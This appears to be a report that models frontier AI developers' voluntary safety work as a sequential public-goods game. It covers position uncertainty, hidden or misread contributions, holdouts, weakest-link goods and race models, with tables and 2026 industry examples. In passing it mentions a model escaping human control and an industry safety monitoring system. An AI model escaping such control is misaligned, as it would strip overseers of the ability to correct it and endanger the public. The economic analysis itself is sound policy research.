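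That conclusion has little practical value unless returns are very high. With twelve developers, these forgiving equilibria require a return of at least about 7.4 for pairs, 9.2 for groups of three and 10.4 for groups of four. At 7.4, a developer gets back 0.61 of every unit it contributes, even if nobody responds. At a return of 3 or 4, developers can use forgiveness to recover from a mistake only if they move one at a time. Anwar and colleagues (2022) conjectured that forgiving equilibria also exist with longer windows, but left the proof for later work.

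### Agreements between countries without enforcement

Anwar and colleagues (2023) apply the model to climate agreements. They write that most theories of such agreements assume some way to enforce promised contributions within a coalition, but the Paris Agreement has no penalty for a signatory that breaks its promise. Their model needs no penalty as long as there are more than two groups. They therefore suggest that a few large blocks of countries may provide more global public goods than one grand coalition that cannot enforce its terms.

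Earlier work on "strategic decentralization" found that a group of countries may choose to leave contribution decisions to its individual members to free-ride more on other groups. The 2023 paper argues that this gains nothing when other groups contribute only after seeing full contribution, because if any member defects, the group loses the later contributions.

The comparison with a grand coalition is correct within the model, but a grand coalition is easy to beat. Its members all choose at once, as in the simultaneous game, where nobody contributes. Among the arrangements that can work, a few large blocks require the highest return. Twelve countries need a return of 4 if they act in three blocks, but only 2.4 if they act in six pairs. The condition of more than two groups also applies only when each country sees one earlier block. If countries could see two, there would have to be at least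 four groups. With only three or four blocks, it is hard to believe that any of them would be unsure how many had already acted.

As evidence that contributions occur, the paper cites a group of Western countries whose economies have grown while emissions from their consumption have fallen. This shows that some reduction can happen without strong enforcement, but cheaper clean energy or domestic politics could have produced the same trend, so it does not test whether countries contribute in order to influence those that come after them.

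### What could count as a group of AI developers

The most useful definition of a group, taken from the crowdfunding example, is a set of developers that decide before they can see one another's choices. Two companies in different countries can therefore belong to the same group, but members of an industry association that watch each other's moves do not form one.

Firms that release models of the same generation are a natural candidate for a group. Preparing a release takes months, so if four companies release comparable models within a few weeks, each has probably decided how much safety work to do before it can see what the other three did. The developers of the next generation can look back at all four. Companies that sign the same commitments on the same day could also form a group if they decide separately whether to carry them out.

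The group model fits AI companies imperfectly because each developer in it moves only once, while the same companies tend to appear in every generation. A company that defects now may suffer for it on its next turn, so the situation is a repeated game with different incentives. The model fits better where each company makes a decision only once, such as whether to adopt a costly safeguard when its models first reach some level of capability.

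Groups of AI developers would also differ in size. The 2023 paper extends its main results to such groups, but one large group can raise the threshold a good deal. Suppose twelve developers form groups of eight, two and two, know these sizes and see one earlier group. If a member of the large group sees a pair ahead of its group, either the other pair or nobody comes after, so its choice controls an average of two units, including its own. It needs a return of 6 to contribute, compared with 4 if the groups were equal. The same is true for a member of a pair that sees the group of eight ahead of it.

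Later developers must also know how many members the earlier group had, because otherwise, as Anwar and colleagues (2022) note, they could not detect a defection. An announcement that eight companies ran a costly safety test does not deter defection if outsiders cannot tell whether the group had eight members or nine.

Groups depend on when information arrives, so a reporting schedule can change their size. For example, twelve developers might each make one decision, a month apart, while an industry body regularly publishes how many contributed since its last report. If developers see only the latest report, monthly publication gives a threshold of 2. Publishing every two, three or four months raises it to 2.4, 3 or 4, and publishing every six months makes contributions impossible to sustain. This comparison holds only if developers remain unsure how many decisions came before theirs and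 how many are still to come. A fixed calendar would tend to reveal their place, which would undo the result. If they do remain unsure, frequent reports covering short periods work better than occasional reports covering long ones.

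## Checking what developers know about their place and about earlier contributions

The thresholds so far assume that a developer with a full window does not know which of the remaining places it holds, but sees every move inside the window and reads each one correctly. AI companies probably know more than this about their place and less about their rivals' recent work. Both differences tend to raise the return needed for developers to contribute. Most of the examples below use six developers so that the sizes of the effects can be compared.

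### Hints about a developer's place

Gallice and Monzón extend their model by giving each developer a private signal about its place. The signal is right with probability λ, and otherwise it points at random to one of the other n − 1 places. A developer whose signal points to the last place has the strongest reason to defect, so the strict rule holds only if that developer is still willing to contribute. For windows of two or more, this requires

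r ≥ 2n / [2 + (n − m − 1)(n − m) / ((n − 1)/(1 − λ) − m)].

For example, with six developers and a window of two, a developer that has seen two contributions controls only its own if it is last. If it is third, fourth or fifth, it controls an average of three, including its own. A developer that believes it is last with probability p therefore expects to control 3 − 2p contributions, and it needs 6/r of them to recover the unit it contributes. If the return r is 3, it needs two, so it contributes only if p is at most one-half.

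Because the window rules out the first two places, it makes the signal more convincing. A developer whose signal is right half the time is 62.5% sure of being last when the signal indicates last place.

| Accuracy of the signal (λ) | Probability of being last if the signal points there | Required r |
|---|---|---|
| 1/6 (no information) | 25% | 2.4 |
| 0.375 | 50% | 3 |
| 0.5 | 62.5% | 3.4 |
| 0.8 | 87% | 4.8 |

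At a return of 3, the strict rule fails once λ exceeds 0.375. Gallice and Monzón point out that for any signal short of certainty, some return below n is high enough for the rule to hold. But this helps little at λ = 0.8, where the required return is so high that a developer gets back 79% of the unit it contributes even if nobody responds.

Working through the case of λ = 0.5 and r = 3 suggests that all six developers would defect, not just the last one. Signals are often wrong, so a developer in the middle of the order may also believe it is last and defect, which stops contributions behind it. A developer whose signal points to fifth place therefore expects to control only 1.8 contributions, so it defects as well. A developer whose signal points to fourth place then expects to control 1.6 and defects too. After that, nobody with a full window controls more than about 1.4. The first two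 developers can predict all this and have no reason to start contributing.

Developers in a small field can easily find hints about their place. If six known companies each announce that they have settled their safety plans, a developer can count the announcements and work out its place, even if it cannot tell what most of the plans contain. The short window therefore limits what developers know about earlier contributions without preventing them from working out their place.

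### When developers choose their moment

In Gallice and Monzón's model, the order of moves is random, but a company has at least some control over when it decides. Under the strict rule, a contributor earns the same wherever it stands in the order, while a defector earns more the later it moves. A developer that plans to defect would therefore want to go last.

Waiting also gives a developer information about its place. If it waits until five others have moved, it knows it is last. The others can foresee this, so the backward induction argument applies again.

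The model gives each developer a single turn, which avoids a further difficulty. In practice, a company that has not yet contributed may have decided against it or may still be deciding, and without a deadline its rivals cannot tell which. If they treat every delay as a defection, they may stop contributing because of a company that was still deciding, but if they wait for a final answer, a defector can put off giving one.

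Developers can also have reasons to contribute early. Gallice and Monzón mention work in which moving in sequence lets contributors release information strategically, for instance when an early gift shows others that a project is worth funding. A developer that understood a safety problem better than its rivals might therefore gain by contributing first. The linear game leaves this out because all its players know what a contribution is worth. *Commitment robust equilibria and endogenous timing* (Van Damme and Hurkens, 1993) examines the more general choice between committing early and waiting to respond.

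The assumption of a random order is most plausible when something outside a company's control forces the decision. A rule requiring a costly safeguard as soon as a model first shows a particular dangerous ability would fit this assumption better than a safety plan that a company can publish whenever it likes. Even then, the company can partly control when the rule applies, because it chooses how fast to train its models.

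### Orders with no known end

Developers may not know how many others will follow them, because new companies can enter the field. This changes the problem, because backward induction needs a last developer to start from.

Suppose each developer believes that, whatever has happened so far, another developer will come after it with probability δ. Each contribution is still worth 0.5 to each developer, as in the example with n = 6 and r = 3. If everyone follows the strict rule, a developer's contribution leads to an expected 1 + δ + δ² + … = 1/(1 − δ) contributions, including its own. It needs two, so it contributes if δ is at least one-half. In general, it contributes if δ is at least 1 minus the value it gets from one contribution.

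The developer can know its exact place in the sequence and still contribute, as long as it does not know that the sequence is about to end. Gallice and Monzón distinguish their own model, whose length is fixed, from games of this kind, which end with some probability after each round and have no maximum length. If everybody knew that the market could never support more than ten frontier developers, the tenth would not contribute, so the ninth would not either, and so on back to the first. The calculation also assumes that a company will still exist to benefit when later ones contribute.

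With six developers and a known end, showing a developer many earlier moves is harmful because it reveals the developer's place. If the end is open, a developer's place hardly matters, so a long record does no harm, though a short one may do harm.

### Short memory and small differences in cost

Bhaskar, Mailath and Morris (2013), in *A Foundation for Markov Equilibria in Sequential Games with Finite Social Memory*, study open-ended games in which players move one at a time and nobody, except possibly one long-lived player, can see far into the past. They prove that only Markov equilibria survive when each player's payoffs also include a small random element that only that player observes, such as an unexpected cost. In a Markov equilibrium, players ignore any past event that no longer affects payoffs.

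The strict rule seems to fail here. In the linear game, earlier contributions add the same amount to a developer's payoff whether it contributes or defects, so players in a Markov equilibrium ignore them. If everyone ignores earlier contributions, nobody is rewarded for contributing.

The reasoning is simplest with a window of one, where each developer sees only the previous developer's move. The fifth developer cannot respond to what the third did, so the fourth faces the same choice whether the third contributed or defected. If the fourth has a single best move, it makes that move in both cases, and the third cannot influence it. If the fourth is indifferent, it could still contribute after a contribution and defect after a defection, but a small private gain or loss from contributing would make it prefer the same move in both cases.

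Gallice and Monzón's six developers avoid this problem because they do not know their place in the order. Seeing a defection is then evidence that a developer is late, with fewer others to influence. With a window of one and a return of 2.3, a developer needs to control about 2.61 contributions to recover the unit it contributes. It expects to control 3 after seeing a contribution and 2.33 after seeing a defection. It therefore has a definite reason to contribute after a contribution and to defect after a defection, and a small enough private cost changes neither choice.

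The same reasoning helps explain forgiveness. At a return of 3, a developer that sees a defection must be indifferent between contributing and defecting, and must forgive about 21% of the time, but it was unclear why it would choose that frequency. Small private differences in cost could replace the random choice. Developers for whom the safety work happened to be slightly cheaper would forgive, and the others would defect. A developer that sees a contribution gains about 0.14 by contributing, so the same small differences would not change its choice.

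Players who know their place can also keep contributing if they see only totals. Bhaskar and colleagues give an example in which each player decides whether to pay 1 so that the previous player receives 2. Each sees only the total that the last two players paid. In one equilibrium, which survives small private costs, everyone pays after a total of 2 and refuses after anything less. A player who sees a total of 1 assumes that the most recent player refused, and concludes that paying now would not lead the next player to pay. The strict rule with a window of two rests on the same reasoning.

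Nor does the theorem cover players who move simultaneously, so the strict rule among groups of developers is not at risk from it.

The result does apply to an open-ended order in which companies know their place, move one at a time and can see which rival made each recent move. This plausibly describes AI companies, which can name and date one another's announcements. Old announcements remain available, but Bhaskar and colleagues note that their logic also covers long-lived players who remember everything and choose strategies that depend only on recent moves. A policy of contributing if the last two rivals did would then be fragile, but the theorem would not cover a policy of contributing only if every rival so far had done so. However, Bhaskar and colleagues suspect that strategies which depend on the distant past break down when information is noisy.

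### Contributions that nobody can see

Suppose the six developers again move in a random order of known length, but each move has the same chance h of staying hidden, and a developer that cannot see its predecessor's move assumes it was a contribution. Gallice and Monzón do not analyse this case, but we can calculate the result from their model because a hidden defection has the same effect for the defector as a forgiven one, in that the next developer still contributes.

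With a window of one, the last of the six developers controls only its own contribution. Each earlier developer controls its own contribution and, if the next developer would have seen it defect, whatever that developer controls. The probability of being seen is 1 − h. With a quarter of moves hidden, the fifth developer controls 1 + 0.75 × 1 = 1.75 contributions, the fourth controls 1 + 0.75 × 1.75 = 2.31, and the same calculation gives the figure for each earlier developer. Since everyone contributes in equilibrium, a developer that sees no defection is equally likely to be in any place from second to sixth. To be willing to contribute, it needs to control 6/r contributions on average across those places.

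| Share of moves hidden | Controlled from 2nd place | From 3rd | From 4th | From 5th | From 6th | Average | Required r |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 5 | 4 | 3 | 2 | 1 | 3 | 2.0 |
| A quarter | 3.05 | 2.73 | 2.31 | 1.75 | 1 | 2.17 | 2.8 |
| Half | 1.94 | 1.88 | 1.75 | 1.5 | 1 | 1.61 | 3.7 |

At a return of 3, full contribution survives if up to about 32% of moves are hidden. A developer that sees a defection must also be willing to defect in turn. It is willing at returns up to 3.1 when a quarter of moves are hidden, and up to 3.9 when half are. Above those returns, developers have to deliberately forgive some defections.

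With a window of two, and moves that are either visible to all or hidden from all, the required returns are 2.4, 2.8 and 3.5. When half the moves are hidden, seeing further back helps. A developer that misses its immediate predecessor's defection may still notice the one before, so a defector is less likely to go unpunished.

These figures assume that contributions and defections are equally likely to stay hidden, which is doubtful if companies choose what to reveal. A company that has done costly safety work would usually want its rivals to know, and one that has skipped it would not. Under the assumption that an unseen move was a contribution, the incentive to contribute depends on the chance that a defection stays hidden, not on how many contributions are visible. If every contributor published its work and every defector kept quiet, most of the record might be open, but nobody would see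 a defection, so nobody would have a reason to contribute.

Developers in that position would do better to treat silence as defection, although this would punish those that contribute but cannot publish, perhaps because the details would help an attacker or expose trade secrets.

### Contributions that look like defections

Suppose the window is one, everyone follows the strict rule, and a developer mistakes its predecessor's contribution for a defection 10% of the time but never mistakes a defection for a contribution. This too is a calculation from the model, not a result that Gallice and Monzón report.

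The first developer contributes. The second reads that correctly with probability 0.9 and contributes too; otherwise it defects. The third contributes only if neither it nor the second has misread anything, which has probability 0.81. A single misreading causes a real defection, and every later developer then defects. Later developers can also misread a developer's own contribution, so contributing from fifth place yields an expected 1 + 0.9 = 1.9 contributions, including its own, from fourth place 1 + 0.9 × 1.9 = 2.71, and so on.

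| Place | Chance of seeing a contribution | Chance of seeing an apparent defection | Contributions it controls |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.90 | 0.10 | 4.10 |
| 3 | 0.81 | 0.19 | 3.44 |
| 4 | 0.73 | 0.27 | 2.71 |
| 5 | 0.66 | 0.34 | 1.90 |
| 6 | 0.59 | 0.41 | 1 |

A developer that sees a contribution is more likely to be early in the order. Weighting the last column by the chances in the second gives an average of 2.79 contributions, so the developer contributes if r is at least 6/2.79, or about 2.15. A developer that sees an apparent defection is more likely to be late. Weighting by the third column gives an average of 2.176, so that developer defects if r is at most 6/2.176, or about 2.76. The strict rule is therefore still an equilibrium when r is between about 2.15 and 2.76, and the minimum return has risen only from 2 to 2.15.

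The effect on how much the developers contribute is much larger. With a misreading rate of 10%, adding the first developer's certain contribution to the second column gives an average of 4.7 contributions out of six, and all six contribute with probability 0.9⁵, or 0.59. With a rate of 20%, the average falls to 3.7 and the probability to 0.33. So some developers may not contribute even when the return comfortably satisfies the condition, and checking only the return would not reveal this.

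Misreadings do more damage in longer orders. Position uncertainty is easier to sustain with more developers, but each extra developer is another chance for the sequence to break. With twelve developers and 10% misreadings, the average is 7.2 contributions, or 60% of the possible total, compared with 78% for six developers.

At a return of 3 the strict rule fails, because a developer that sees an apparent defection would rather contribute and restart the sequence. Such forgiveness raises total contributions even if no developer ever intends to free-ride. In one equilibrium, developers forgive apparent defections about 12% of the time, and the average rises to 5.0 contributions, with a 63% chance that all six contribute.

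Errors also weaken the earlier case for a window of two, which seemed safer without them for six developers at a return of r = 3 because it needed no forgiveness. When two moves are visible, two later developers read each contribution, so if they make mistakes independently, there are more chances for one of them to misread it. With a 10% error rate, the average is then 4.4 contributions, and all six developers contribute with probability 0.43.

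In that calculation the second developer contributes regardless of what it sees. It knows from its incomplete window that it is second and that the first developer always contributes in equilibrium, so it attributes any apparent defection to a misreading. A third developer that sees both moves may still react, so the first developer does not lose all its influence. But the second developer's indifference to evidence is an example of a well-known problem with noisy observation.

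### When slight noise removes the value of going first

Bagwell (1995), in *Commitment and observability in games*, found that even slight noise in what a later player observes can remove the advantage of moving first. Huck and Müller (1998), in *Perfect versus imperfect observability*, tested this with a game that shows the logic well. A leader chooses S or C, and a follower then makes the same choice. The payoffs in German marks, with the leader's first, were:

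| | Follower chooses S | Follower chooses C |
|---|---|---|
| Leader chooses S | 4.80, 2.40 | 1.60, 0.80 |
| Leader chooses C | 6.40, 3.20 | 3.20, 4.80 |

The follower does best by matching the leader. If the follower can see the leader's choice, the leader picks S, expecting the follower to do the same, and earns 4.80.

Suppose the follower sees a signal that is wrong 1% of the time. If the follower is certain that the leader chose S, it will choose S even when the signal indicates C, because it will treat the signal as an error. But a leader who knows this can switch to C and earn 6.40. So there is no equilibrium in which the leader chooses S with certainty. The only equilibrium without random choices is for both to choose C, as they would if they moved simultaneously.

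Van Damme and Hurkens (1997), in *Games with Imperfectly Observable Commitment*, replied that this conclusion depends on ruling out random choices. If players may randomise and the noise is small, the game always has an equilibrium close to the outcome without noise. With a 10% error rate in Huck and Müller's game, the leader chooses S nine times in ten. When a follower receives the signal for C, it is equally likely that the leader chose C and that the signal was wrong. The follower is therefore indifferent between S and C, and it chooses S 37.5% of the time, which makes the leader indifferent too. The leader earns 4.60 on average, slightly less than 4.80. Güth, Kirchsteiger and Ritzberger (1996), in *Imperfectly Observable Commitments in n-Player Games*, extended the analysis to several leaders and followers. They found that, except for special payoffs, at least one outcome of the game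 without noise remains approximately an equilibrium outcome when small noise is added.

Huck and Müller's participants, economics students in Berlin, behaved much as the reply suggests. With 1% noise, 19 of the 20 leaders chose S in the fifth and final round. With 10% noise, about half did so in early play, but in a longer session 9 of 11 leaders chose S in each of the last three rounds. Followers mostly believed the signal they saw, and answered a signal for S with C in only 16 of 212 cases. This learning may not be guaranteed elsewhere. In *Loss of Commitment?*, Schlag and Oechsler compared several models of how players adapt in Bagwell's example, and found that all but one could lead to the outcome where the leader has no advantage.

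Bagwell's argument has little force against the misreading example with a window of one. A developer in that example does not know whether its predecessor was first and certain to contribute, or came later and may have defected after a misreading. Under the strict rule, about 69% of apparent defections are real. More importantly, an apparent defection makes it more likely that the developer is late in the order, which gives it a reason to defect whether or not the reading was correct. The misreadings cause enough real defections that the evidence remains worth using, much as the leader's occasional choice of C does in the equilibrium that van Damme and Hurkens describe.

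If the developers know the order, the argument applies in full. A developer that knows its predecessor is certain to contribute will ignore any sign that the predecessor did not. This is another reason not to let developers learn their place, even where the end of the order is open.

### When it costs something to look

A related objection matters more here. *The Fragility of Commitment* shows that in many standard games, when the follower must pay a small cost to observe the leader's action, equilibrium payoffs are the same as if the follower could not observe it at all. The follower already knows what the leader does in equilibrium, so it won't pay to check.

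The same reasoning applies to six developers that never misread one another. In the equilibrium with full contribution, a developer expects the record to show no defections, so looking at it cannot change its decision. If looking takes any money or effort, the developer contributes without looking. But once its predecessors realise that nobody looks, they can defect without consequences.

Misreadings give developers a small incentive to look at what their predecessors did. With a window of one, a return of 2.5 and a 10% error rate, looking changes the decision only when the developer sees an apparent defection, which happens about 26% of the time. Defecting is then better than contributing by 0.093, so looking is worth about 0.025. A developer would therefore spend at most 2.5% of the cost of a contribution on it. That might cover reading a published report, but probably not an independent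 test of a rival's safeguards.

The objection has answers in theory. *The Fragility of Commitment* itself finds that commitment regains its value if players are less than fully rational, for example if they sometimes make mistakes, and more often make mistakes that lose them little. Pelosse (2024), in *Sequential Contests When the Precision of Observation Is Endogenous*, lets the second player in a contest pay for a more or less precise signal, and finds an equilibrium with random choices in which the first player keeps the full value of committing. Neither result concerns position uncertainty, so they show only that costly observation need not destroy the value of commitment. It would be safer if information about recent safety work reached every developer at almost no cost, whether or not they had a reason to look for it.

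## Estimating what each developer gains from the others' safety work

Each developer gets back r/n of every unit contributed, so dividing the threshold by n turns it into a question about money. For developers who move one at a time, Gallice and Monzón's condition becomes

r/n ≥ 2/(n − m + 1).

If six developers each see one earlier move, every dollar any of them spends on safety must therefore be worth at least 33 cents to each of the six. The minimum is 40 cents if they see two earlier moves, and 50 cents if they act in three pairs and see one earlier pair.

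A company could ask itself how much it would pay to have a rival spend another dollar on safety. If each company would pay 20 cents, six developers cannot meet the threshold, whatever the window. Twenty developers with a window of two could, because each needs to value the rival's dollar at only about 11 cents. A published tool would still be worth as much to each company with twenty developers, because its value to one company doesn't fall when others use it.

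Only benefits to the developers count towards r. Suppose a dollar of safety work spares the public $50 of harm but saves each of the six developers only 5 cents. Then r is 0.3, and the developers have no reason to pay for the work even as a group. This may be common for the worst disasters, since a company cannot lose more than it is worth and most of the damage would fall on other people.

The threshold also assumes that a contributor gains no more from its own dollar than its rivals do. If the work brings the contributor an extra 50 cents, it has only 50 cents left to recover, and with a window of two the required benefit to each developer falls from 40 cents to 20. If contributing instead costs it another 25 cents in lost advantage, the required benefit rises to 50 cents. The required benefit therefore depends on the kind of safety work.

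### Which safety work benefits rivals

Published research and tools come closest to the linear game, because the author pays for the work and every rival can use the result. But publication can also reveal information that helps rivals compete. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) examined how far AI was speeding up Anthropic's own research. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, could share its main conclusions about risk, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, saying that the information "could accelerate other AI developers". A developer that included such details in a safety paper would lose some competitive advantage on top of what it spent on the research.

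Incident reports take little effort to write and could be very useful to rivals. Any developer that tests its models' offensive cyber skills can check its own defences against an account of OpenAI's July 2026 breach, which reached the code-hosting firm Hugging Face. The main drawback for the reporting company is the damage to its reputation, and some of the customers it loses may go to the rivals that learn from the report.

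Safeguards on a developer's own models may largely pay for themselves. After the breach, OpenAI introduced a monitoring system for its riskiest work. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI's safety monitoring adds about 20% compute overhead*, reports that the system adds about 20% to the computing cost of the work it covers. The monitoring protects OpenAI's systems and its standing with customers. Rivals also benefit if it prevents an attack on them or a public reaction against the whole industry, but OpenAI might well pay for it even without those benefits to rivals. Rivals that see a developer adopt a safeguard that pays for itself learn little about whether that developer would contribute to safety work that costs it more than it gains.

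Delay is different because rivals can profit from it directly. OpenAI stopped reinforcement-learning training, which improves models through trial and error, on its newest models for two weeks. It also put its largest planned training run on hold. Anthropic said it did not need to slow down. Fortune (2026) reported that Anthropic had dropped a promise to unilaterally hold back any new model it did not yet know how to make safe. According to Tom's Hardware, Anthropic would pause only if rivals at or near the frontier verifiably did the same.

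The linear game leaves out sales that move from one developer to another, but we can add them. Suppose a delay costs a developer $1 in sales, and 20 cents of that goes to each of its five rivals. Each later rival that also delays gives 20 cents back. With a window of two, the delay then has to bring each developer 28 cents of safety benefit, compared with 40 cents for a dollar spent on research. This assumes that customers return as easily as they leave. If a developer that falls behind cannot catch up, later delays give nothing back, and the requirement returns to at least 40 cents.

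The same amount of safety work can affect competition differently depending on what a lab gives up to do it. Gan (2026), in *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute*, models a lab that divides its computing power among capability research, safety research and customers. If extra safety research takes computing power from customers, new capabilities arrive when they would have anyway. If it takes computing power from capability research, they arrive later, which gives safety researchers more time but in a race would also give rivals a chance to get ahead.

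### What the spending figures can tell us

No published figure allows an estimate of r. The most specific number is Anthropic's estimate that safety work used about 6% of its computing power for AI research and development from July 13 to 20, 2026, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Estimated Safety Work Used 6% of AI Research Compute in July* (2026). Anthropic explains in *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* that it publishes its allocation of computing power to give the public a better view of AI development. The 6% covers one company for eight days, and it measures the computing power used for safety work rather than the work's value to everyone else, which r depends on.

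Low spending does not show that r is low either. In the opinion column *Anthropic, OpenAI Talk Safety. Headcounts Don't*, Olson (2026) used a rough staffing estimate to argue that investment in safety roles looks tiny beside spending on making models more powerful. Companies would spend little if safety work were worth little to them, but also if it were worth a great deal and each hoped the others would pay for it.

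In one baseline case of Gan's model, moving computing power from customers to safety research early on cuts the probability of catastrophe from 75% to 51%. With a lower starting risk, the drop is from 25% to 14%. These results depend on assumed relationships between research and risk. The model also has only one lab and a regulator, so it does not estimate how much one developer gains from another's safety work.

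Better accounts would help in estimating what safety work costs each developer. *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (Dean and Larsen, 2026) proposes that companies log all their computing work by type and publish the totals. Dean and Larsen argue that robust auditing could keep the error to about 6%, even if companies tried hard to cheat. Someone would still have to estimate how much each project lowered the risk to rivals.

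An invented example shows how sensitive the answer is to the estimated reduction in risk. A project costs $100 million, and a disaster would cost each of six developers $100 billion. If the project lowers the probability of disaster by 0.04 percentage points, it is worth $40 million to each developer, or 40 cents per dollar spent, which is exactly enough for a window of two. If the true reduction is a third as large, the project is worth 13 cents per dollar to each and r is 0.8, so the six should not fund it even together. If the reduction is three times as large, the project is worth $1.20 per dollar to each, and any one of them would gain by funding it alone. A threefold error in either direction is therefore enough to cover every case in the theory, and estimates of disaster risk differ by much more than that.

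### When one developer never contributes

Developers probably gain unequal amounts from safety work, and each of them has to meet the threshold. A company that gets back only 10 cents per dollar it contributes will not contribute, no matter what it sees. Suppose everyone knows that one of the six developers is such a company, but not where it comes in the order. Suppose also that the window is one and the other five follow the strict rule.

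Every developer that moves before the holdout contributes, and every developer that moves after it defects. The number of contributors among the other five therefore ranges from zero, if the holdout moves first, to five, if it moves last, and averages 2.5.

The others must also be willing to follow the rule. A developer that sees a contribution knows that the holdout has not moved yet, because the holdout's defection would have spread to everyone after it. If the developer contributes, those after it will therefore contribute only until the holdout's turn. Averaged over the possible positions of the developer and the holdout, the developer's choice determines 2 contributions, including its own, so it needs a return of at least 3.

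A developer that sees a defection knows that the holdout has already moved. If it contributes, everyone after it will too, so it will carry out the threat to defect only if the return is at most 2.57, the same limit as without a holdout. The strict rule would need a return that is both above 3 and at most 2.57, so it is not an equilibrium at any return.

With six developers and no holdout, seeing a defection was a sign that few others were left to influence. Adding the holdout reverses this, so developers have more reason to contribute after seeing a defection than after seeing a contribution. Forgiving some defections does not help, because the reversal occurs however often developers forgive.

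The other five can do better if they know which company is the holdout and can leave its moves out of the record. They then play among themselves, and for them to contribute, each dollar must be worth 40 cents to each of them if they see one of the others' moves, or 50 cents if they see two. At 50 cents, each contributor nets $1.50 and the holdout nets $2.50, whereas each company would have netted $2 if all six had contributed. A company therefore gains by persuading the rest that it will never contribute, as long as they keep contributing. Some AI companies have stayed out of safety agreements, though not necessarily for this reason.

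### When the least careful developer sets the risk

So far each contribution has added the same amount to the shared good. The economist Jack Hirshleifer described two other kinds of public good. In a "weakest-link" good, the smallest contribution determines what everyone gets, as when a flood breaks through the lowest stretch of a sea wall. In a "best-shot" good, only the largest contribution counts, as when one team finds a cure that everybody can use.

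AI safety has elements of all three. If several companies each fix different faults in a shared testing tool, their work adds up. A single published method for detecting deception in models may be enough for everyone, so it is closer to a best-shot good. Safety is a weakest-link good if any one developer could release a model that escapes human control, because the others' precautions may then provide little protection.

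Suppose instead that safety is a weakest-link good, so that each of six developers gets 3 if all six contribute one unit, and nothing otherwise. Full contribution again leaves each with a net 2, but a developer that expects the other five to contribute no longer gains by defecting, since it would get 0 instead of 2. It may still hold back if it doubts that the others will contribute. Contributing is worthwhile only if the chance that all five others contribute is at least one in three. If they decide independently and are equally likely to contribute, each must be at least about 80% likely to do so.

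This also reverses the earlier advice about information, because a complete record now helps and position uncertainty is unnecessary. A developer that knows it is last and has seen five contributions gains 2 by contributing, so it does. The fifth developer can foresee this and also contributes, and the same reasoning applies back to the first. The threat to defect after a defection is also credible, because once one developer has failed to contribute, any further contribution is wasted, and a known holdout therefore ends all contributions.

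Harrison and Hirshleifer (1987), in *An Experimental Evaluation of Weakest-Link/Best-Shot Models of Public Goods*, tested the three kinds of good in experiments where players moved in sequence. As the theory predicts, they found the least free-riding with weakest-link goods and the most with best-shot goods. Uncertainty about costs makes the weakest-link case harder. Barbieri and Malueg, in *Voluntary Provision of Public Goods with Private Information*, study weakest-link goods when each contributor knows only its own costs. They find several equilibria, and even the best is inefficient. A developer may reasonably fear that another has unusually high costs and will do too little.

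Best-shot goods are the worst fit for Gallice and Monzón's result. In their model, contributors recover their money because contributing leads others to contribute later, but a second solution adds nothing once one team has solved the problem. If the solution is worth more to a single developer than it costs, someone may fund it, though each would prefer to wait for a rival to do so; otherwise, nobody will. Developers could make their contributions add up again by working on different problems, but that requires some coordination.

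Whether safety is closer to a sum or to a weakest-link good depends on how dangerous a single careless developer is. Suppose there are six developers, and each careless one has a 10% chance of causing a disaster that hits everyone. One developer's precautions cut the total risk by 10 percentage points if the other five are careful, and by 5.9 points if all five are careless. The linear game is a tolerable approximation in that range. If each careless developer has a 50% chance of causing a disaster, the same precautions cut the risk by 50 points if the other five are careful, but by only 1.6 points if all five are careless. The linear game is misleading in this case, because a developer's reason to be careful depends almost entirely on whether the others are.

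### Races in which the winner's safety decides

*Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) warns that those willing to abandon safety may be the first to build superintelligence. *Racing to the precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models this concern simply. Each of n teams has a capability, drawn at random between 0 and μ, and chooses a level of safety s between 0 and 1. Its score is its capability minus its safety, and the team with the highest score builds the first powerful AI. That team succeeds with probability s and otherwise causes a disaster. When μ is large, differences in capability matter more to who wins than reducing safety does.

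A team that wins without causing a disaster gets 1, and a disaster gives every team 0. If a rival wins without a disaster, a team gets 1 − e, where e measures the enmity between teams. The losing teams gain as much from the winner's precautions as the winner does when e = 0, but nothing when e = 1, because a rival's success is then as bad for them as a disaster. The benefit of safety work to rivals therefore depends on how much developers mind losing, whereas the linear game treats it as fixed.

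If no team knows any capability, including its own, all choose the same safety level s and each has a 1/n chance of winning. If one team lowers its safety by a small amount ε, its chance of winning rises by ε/μ, and winning is worth se more to it than losing. But it also raises the risk of disaster by ε in the 1/n of cases where it would have won anyway. The gain and loss balance at s = μ/(en), capped at 1.

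The model's best-known finding is that more information can make the race more dangerous. With six teams and e = 1, the formulas give these probabilities of disaster:

| Importance of capability (μ) | Teams know no capabilities | Teams know only their own | Teams know everyone's |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 50% | 57% | 60% |
| 6 | 0% | 14% | 38% |
| 12 | 0% | 0.2% | 22% |

A team that knows only its own capability takes large risks only if it is weak, and a weak team rarely wins against five others. When everyone's capability is public, the leader cuts safety to stay ahead if the second team is close behind, however capable the leader is. But public information can also be safer than private information. With e = 0.5 and μ = 1, the risk is 72% when teams know everyone's capability and 76% when they know only their own. Having fewer teams also reduces the risk. With e = 1 and μ = 6, the risk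 under public information is 16% with two teams, down from 38% with more teams.

This does not contradict Gallice and Monzón, because their developers see one another's contributions, while these teams see one another's capabilities. In practice, a company that reports on its safety work may also reveal its progress. When OpenAI explained its pause in August 2026, it disclosed that an unreleased model called Astra had done so well in internal tests that the company could not rule out a "critical" level of cyber risk. Its rivals learned both that OpenAI was holding back and how strong its next model might be. Learning about the model's strength could be harmful because, according to *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025), developers often cut planned safety evaluations short to respond to a competitor's breakthrough. A useful record would show that a developer had done the safety work while revealing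 as little as possible about the model.

### When the leader can still lose

In Armstrong and colleagues' model, the team with the highest score always wins. *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races* (Emery-Xu, Park and Trager, 2023) models two states competing to build a dangerous military technology, with the winner decided partly by luck. The model's "decisiveness" sets how much a small lead improves a state's chance of winning. At a decisiveness of 6, a state that matches its rival's capability but gives up 0.1 of safety wins about 65% of the time. At a decisiveness of 1, it wins about 52% of the time, so giving up safety gains it little.

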